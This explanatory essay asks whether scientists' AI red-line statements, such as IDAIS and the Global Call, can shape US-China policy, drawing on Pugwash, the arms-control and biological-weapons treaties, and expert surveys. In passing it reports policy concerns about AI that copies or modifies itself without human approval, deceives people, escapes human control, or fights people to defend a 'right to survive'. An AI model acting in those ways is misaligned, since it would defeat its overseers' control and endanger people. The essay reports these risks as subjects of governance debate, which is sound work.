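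The last step, the scientists' influence on the decision, is the least certain. There is little direct evidence of what advice Soviet leaders received. The leaders also wanted an arms-control success, and they may already have concluded that missile defence would not work, in which case they gave up little by limiting it. Rani thinks it about equally likely that the leaders would have agreed anyway and that the scientists' argument was crucial. In either case, the scientists succeeded when leaders already had other reasons to want a deal.

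Participants have tended to be more confident about Pugwash's influence. *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (Karnofsky, 2019) summarises research in which people closely involved in the negotiations credited Pugwash with helping to bring about both treaties. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who headed the Soviet Pugwash group, listed six agreements that he thought had resulted from Pugwash proposals, including the Biological Weapons Convention. His list appeared in a 1972 report quoted by ICTP, a physics institute in Italy. But he wrote the report to justify continued government support, according to *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019).

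The missile-defence case differs from AI in two ways. Governments could count large radars and launchers from satellites, but nobody can count a model's abilities. The American scientists also changed the minds of Soviet colleagues who had disagreed with them, whereas most IDAIS participants were already worried about catastrophic risk when they arrived. Most of the people they need to persuade do not attend.

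### Why scientists' agreement may go no further

The IDAIS organisers invite participants to discuss extreme risks, so people who think those risks are fanciful have little reason to attend or sign. Agreement between 13 signatories working in China and 11 from elsewhere therefore shows that concerned experts inside and outside China can settle on the same wording. It doesn't show what AI experts as a whole think, in China or elsewhere.

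Signatories also cannot bind their governments, and usually cannot bind their employers either. They have the most leverage when they can withhold their work. Anthropic's $200 million contract with the American military restricted the use of its AI for domestic mass surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the company refused to drop those limits, according to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Over a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their own companies to uphold the same limits. A government can respond by finding another supplier, and in June President Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly restrict how the agencies use AI.

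States can also decide when their scientists talk to foreign colleagues. Evangelista and colleagues note that China controlled its Pugwash delegation to serve state interests. Chinese scientists attended the first meetings, stopped coming in the early 1960s as China built its own bomb, and did not return until 1985. In the early 1960s, the US State Department also barred members of an official arms-control advisory board from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

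A dialogue can be useful even under state control. The Soviet government monitored its delegation closely, partly because it hoped to use Pugwash for propaganda, and Soviet leaders may have learned of the American argument through that monitoring. Beijing may similarly learn something from dialogues that it permits for diplomatic reasons. But a government can withdraw its permission when a dialogue is no longer useful to it, and a Chinese signatory is unlikely to campaign publicly against a decision by the Party.

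### How close are the signatories to power?

Xue Lan of Tsinghua University has the clearest advisory role among the Chinese signatories. He has chaired the national expert committee on AI governance that China's science ministry set up in 2019. Yi Zeng has been a member of that committee and served on the UN secretary-general's advisory body on AI. Both therefore have official channels for their views, but as advisers they can only recommend rules.

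Andrew Yao's influence seems to rest more on prestige than on an advisory post. He is the only Turing Award winner working in China, and President Xi Jinping wrote to him in June 2024 to praise his work in education and research. The letter suggests that officials would be willing to hear from Yao, but it wasn't about AI risk, so it isn't evidence that they accept his views on it.

Western signatories have strong links to parliaments and international bodies. Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report, testified before the US Senate in 2023. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* also lists two members of Britain's House of Lords, a vice president of Italy's lower house and an adviser to Nigeria's education minister. None of the prominent signatories whose jobs it lists works in the US executive branch, which negotiates with Beijing.

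The Chinese signatories therefore seem to have better formal access to the government that matters for a US-China deal. The Americans are freer to mobilise voters and legislators, which may be more useful if the history of the test ban is a guide. Physicists did not have easy access to people in power during the Cold War either. Physics Today's *Unarmed Forces*, a review of Evangelista's book on the subject, notes that institutions in the US and the Soviet Union were inclined to dismiss scientists as "amateurs".

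### Has a dialogue text become official policy?

The closest match in wording comes from Seoul, where ministers warned about models that replicate without explicit human approval. The IDAIS scientists had used almost the same words in their red line ten weeks earlier. The drafters may well have borrowed the phrase, or both groups may have taken it from earlier research. The ministers described such replication as a risk but did not adopt the scientists' prohibition, and China did not sign their statement.

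The resemblance between the scientists' list and Chinese policy is also weaker evidence of the scientists' influence than it looks. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, covered some of the same dangers in its framework six months after the IDAIS meeting in Beijing. But its security requirements for generative AI, published in February 2024, before that meeting, had already told companies to be cautious about models able to deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves (quoted in Wasil and Durgin, 2024, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*). Chinese officials evidently had these dangers in mind before the scientists listed them as red lines.

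Official interest also varied over time. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a 2024 version of the same TC260 standard mentioned the use of AI to create chemical or biological weapons, but that a later draft did not. The committee then covered those weapons in its framework that September.

Xue Lan's committee, an official body, offers a more promising example. In September 2021 it published ethical norms under which people should ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xi used almost the same wording in his Global AI Governance Initiative two years later. His drafters may not have taken it from the committee, but the similarity suggests that Chinese experts have more influence when they write for the government than when they take part in international dialogues. The wording was also too vague to prohibit much.

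The November 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons is the best candidate for an idea that started outside government and that both governments later accepted. Experts had discussed AI and nuclear command for years. But the United States, Britain and France had already made the same commitment officially in 2022, so Beijing could have taken the idea from them rather than from the experts.

Specialised treaty bodies may offer another route. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* reports that in March 2026 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons began developing a list of ways people could misuse AI for chemical weapons. Its experts work within a treaty that China and the United States have both joined, so their conclusions could reach governments through an existing institution. The list could inform a red line but would not itself be one.

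### Do the signatories speak for other experts?

At a meeting during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, described the Global Call as "a very strong consensus", according to Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*. Two papers comparing American and Chinese texts show more limited agreement.

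Wasil and Durgin collected public statements by officials and leading experts, and found concern in both countries about AI escaping human control and about an "intelligence explosion". One of their Chinese examples is Fang Binxing, a designer of China's internet censorship system, who warned that AI systems defending a "right to survive" could fight people. Siddiqui and colleagues coded 430 passages from policy and company documents and graded how far the two countries agreed on each subject.

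| | Wasil and Durgin | Siddiqui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Public statements by officials and prominent experts | 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, mostly from 2023 or later |
| Selection | Searches for terms such as "existential risk", keeping statements that acknowledged extreme risks | Policy databases and company papers, leaving out international declarations and think-tank reports |
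| Clearest overlap | Loss of control, intelligence explosions and risks from general-purpose AI as capable as people | Poor reliability and too little transparency for users |
| Notable difference | Chinese texts also treat politically forbidden content as a security risk | Chinese tests focus more on content, American ones more on dangerous abilities |
| Main limit | Cannot show how common the concern is | Cannot show which limits a government would accept |

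Wasil and Durgin's method could only find agreement about extreme risks, because they excluded statements that denied those risks. They acknowledge that they did not try to describe the debate over how likely the risks are. Even so, they attribute concern about existential risk to an "influential minority" of scholars in China.

Siddiqui and colleagues looked more broadly and found the strongest agreement on ordinary product quality. A government can want reliable chatbots without accepting any of the scientists' red lines. They found only moderate overlap on dangerous capabilities, with more on weapons than on persuasion or self-replication. CAICT, the Chinese industry ministry's think tank, tested models for knowledge of hazardous chemicals, but classed the subject under content security, alongside gambling and pornography. American officials were more interested in how much a model would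 help someone build a weapon.

The paper's grades also depend partly on judgement. Two researchers graded each case of overlap and settled disagreements by discussion, without a formal measure of how consistently the team had coded the passages. Saad Siddiqui, one of the two main contributors, worked for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS.

Surveys could provide better evidence, but none appears to have asked Chinese and Western AI researchers the same questions about red lines. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Those who earned their first degree in China typically expected AI to outperform people at every task within 28 years, compared with 76 years for those who earned theirs in the United States. People who expect very capable AI sooner might worry about it sooner, but might also be more eager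 to build it.

In a later survey of 2,778 researchers, conducted in 2023, Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. That is too many to dismiss as a fringe, but far from unanimity. Even researchers who fear extinction may think red lines are the wrong remedy.

Some prominent experts disagree with the signatories. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens human existence. In China, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, argued in 2023 that failing to develop AI would be the greatest source of insecurity. The same year, Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed AI institute in Beijing, urged the government to give human-level AI the priority it once gave to nuclear weapons and satellites. Zhu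 made the proposal as a member of China's top political advisory body, so the signatories are not the only Chinese scientists with access to officials.

### What is a signature worth?

The organisers of the Global Call cite many earlier agreements as precedents, including the Biological Weapons Convention, a UNESCO recommendation on AI and a UN declaration on human cloning. All three show that governments can agree on a prohibition, but they are weaker evidence that governments will comply with it or that it will be meaningful.

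#### The Biological Weapons Convention

Scientists helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, advised the Nixon administration before the United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, which made a treaty easier to reach. The Soviet Union signed in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme, eventually employing tens of thousands of people. By most accounts Yuri Ovchinnikov, a senior member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had used his access to Soviet leaders to encourage the expansion.

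In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, found this explanation plausible during the 1980s, then led a team to the city in 1992 that showed the anthrax had come from the facility. Even a leading expert with Soviet contacts could not verify compliance without access to the site. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the biological weapons programme that year, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force.

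The convention was still worth having. It gave governments a clear rule to accuse Moscow of breaking, and almost no country now openly defends biological weapons. But the Soviet case suggests that a government can sign an AI red line sincerely, cynically or while its own institutions are divided, and that its rivals may be unable to tell which for decades.

#### UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics

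In 2021 UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation that governments not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. An expert group that included Yi Zeng had written the first draft. In this case, experts' work led to a text that China and many Western countries accepted, though not the United States, which had left UNESCO.

Governments could agree on the UNESCO recommendation partly because it is not binding and does not define social scoring or mass surveillance. They evidently committed to very different things by accepting the same text. China could accept it and still describe its own systems as public security. In the EU, a ban on social scoring gained legal force only through the AI Act.

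#### The declaration on human cloning

In 2001, France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning, the creation of cloned babies. Hardly any government wanted to allow the practice. But the United States and others insisted that the treaty also ban cloning embryos for medical research, which Britain and China permitted. The wider proposal split the UN General Assembly, and in 2005 the majority settled for a non-binding declaration against all human cloning that was incompatible with human dignity.

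The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* credits the declaration with establishing a crucial global norm. Nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned baby since, but national laws and the medical risks explain that at least as well as the declaration does. The treaty failed because some of the countries that agreed on a narrow prohibition tried to add a broader one. AI campaigners could repeat the mistake by making agreement on engineered pathogens depend on agreement about surveillance.

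### Objections to red lines

Critics object even to red lines that both sides might sign, partly because they consider them too vague to enforce. The campaign replies that scientists and diplomats should settle the definitions together, and it has begun to add detail. Its cyberattack example now covers AI that can carry out every stage of an attack on well-defended infrastructure, or find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. This is clearer than "serious" harm, but regulators would still have to decide whose defences to use as the standard.

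Other critics fear that a precise rule will be too rigid. A limit that makes sense today could block useful systems after researchers have found a way to make them safe. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke surveyed comparable treaties and found none that set out specific conditions for ending the whole agreement, though many let a country withdraw. He recommends a fixed period after which a new organisation would decide what conditions must be met before governments relax the limit. He would also let countries leave in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

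Finke considers letting a council of scientists decide when it is safe to raise the limit. That would turn scientific agreement directly into policy, but he warns that governments might reject it for that reason. They could weigh unemployment, military power and extinction differently from the council, and would not want outsiders to overrule them. Governments could more easily delegate narrower technical questions, such as whether researchers can prove that a system meets a particular safety requirement.

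A third group objects that talk of future catastrophe distracts from harm that AI already does. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other researchers made this argument in 2023, pointing to exploited workers, biased systems and the concentration of power in a few companies. The organisers of the Global Call have responded partly by widening their list to include surveillance, impersonation and children's safety. Kate Crawford, known for her work on the social and environmental harm AI does now, signed the call. But the wider list includes the subjects on which China and the West are least likely to agree, so campaigners may have to choose between keeping a broad domestic coalition and securing a short international treaty.

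The objection that matters most in Washington and Beijing is that red lines would slow one country and help its rival. According to Communications of the ACM, an organiser of the call raised the fear at the September 2025 meeting that red lines would "stop innovation". Aguirre replied that unregulated development was not the same as progress, and pointed to past cooperation on nuclear technology. His reply answers the claim that any limit is harmful, but not the worry that only one side will obey it.

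The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* addresses that worry by asking for a binding treaty and an independent body to verify it, so that companies could not escape the rules by moving to a more permissive country. If both governments complied, neither would gain an advantage from the other's restraint. The missile-defence treaty worked on this principle for 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. Each side could see whether the other was building a national missile defence, but an AI model could give a country a lead before anyone outside knew it existed.
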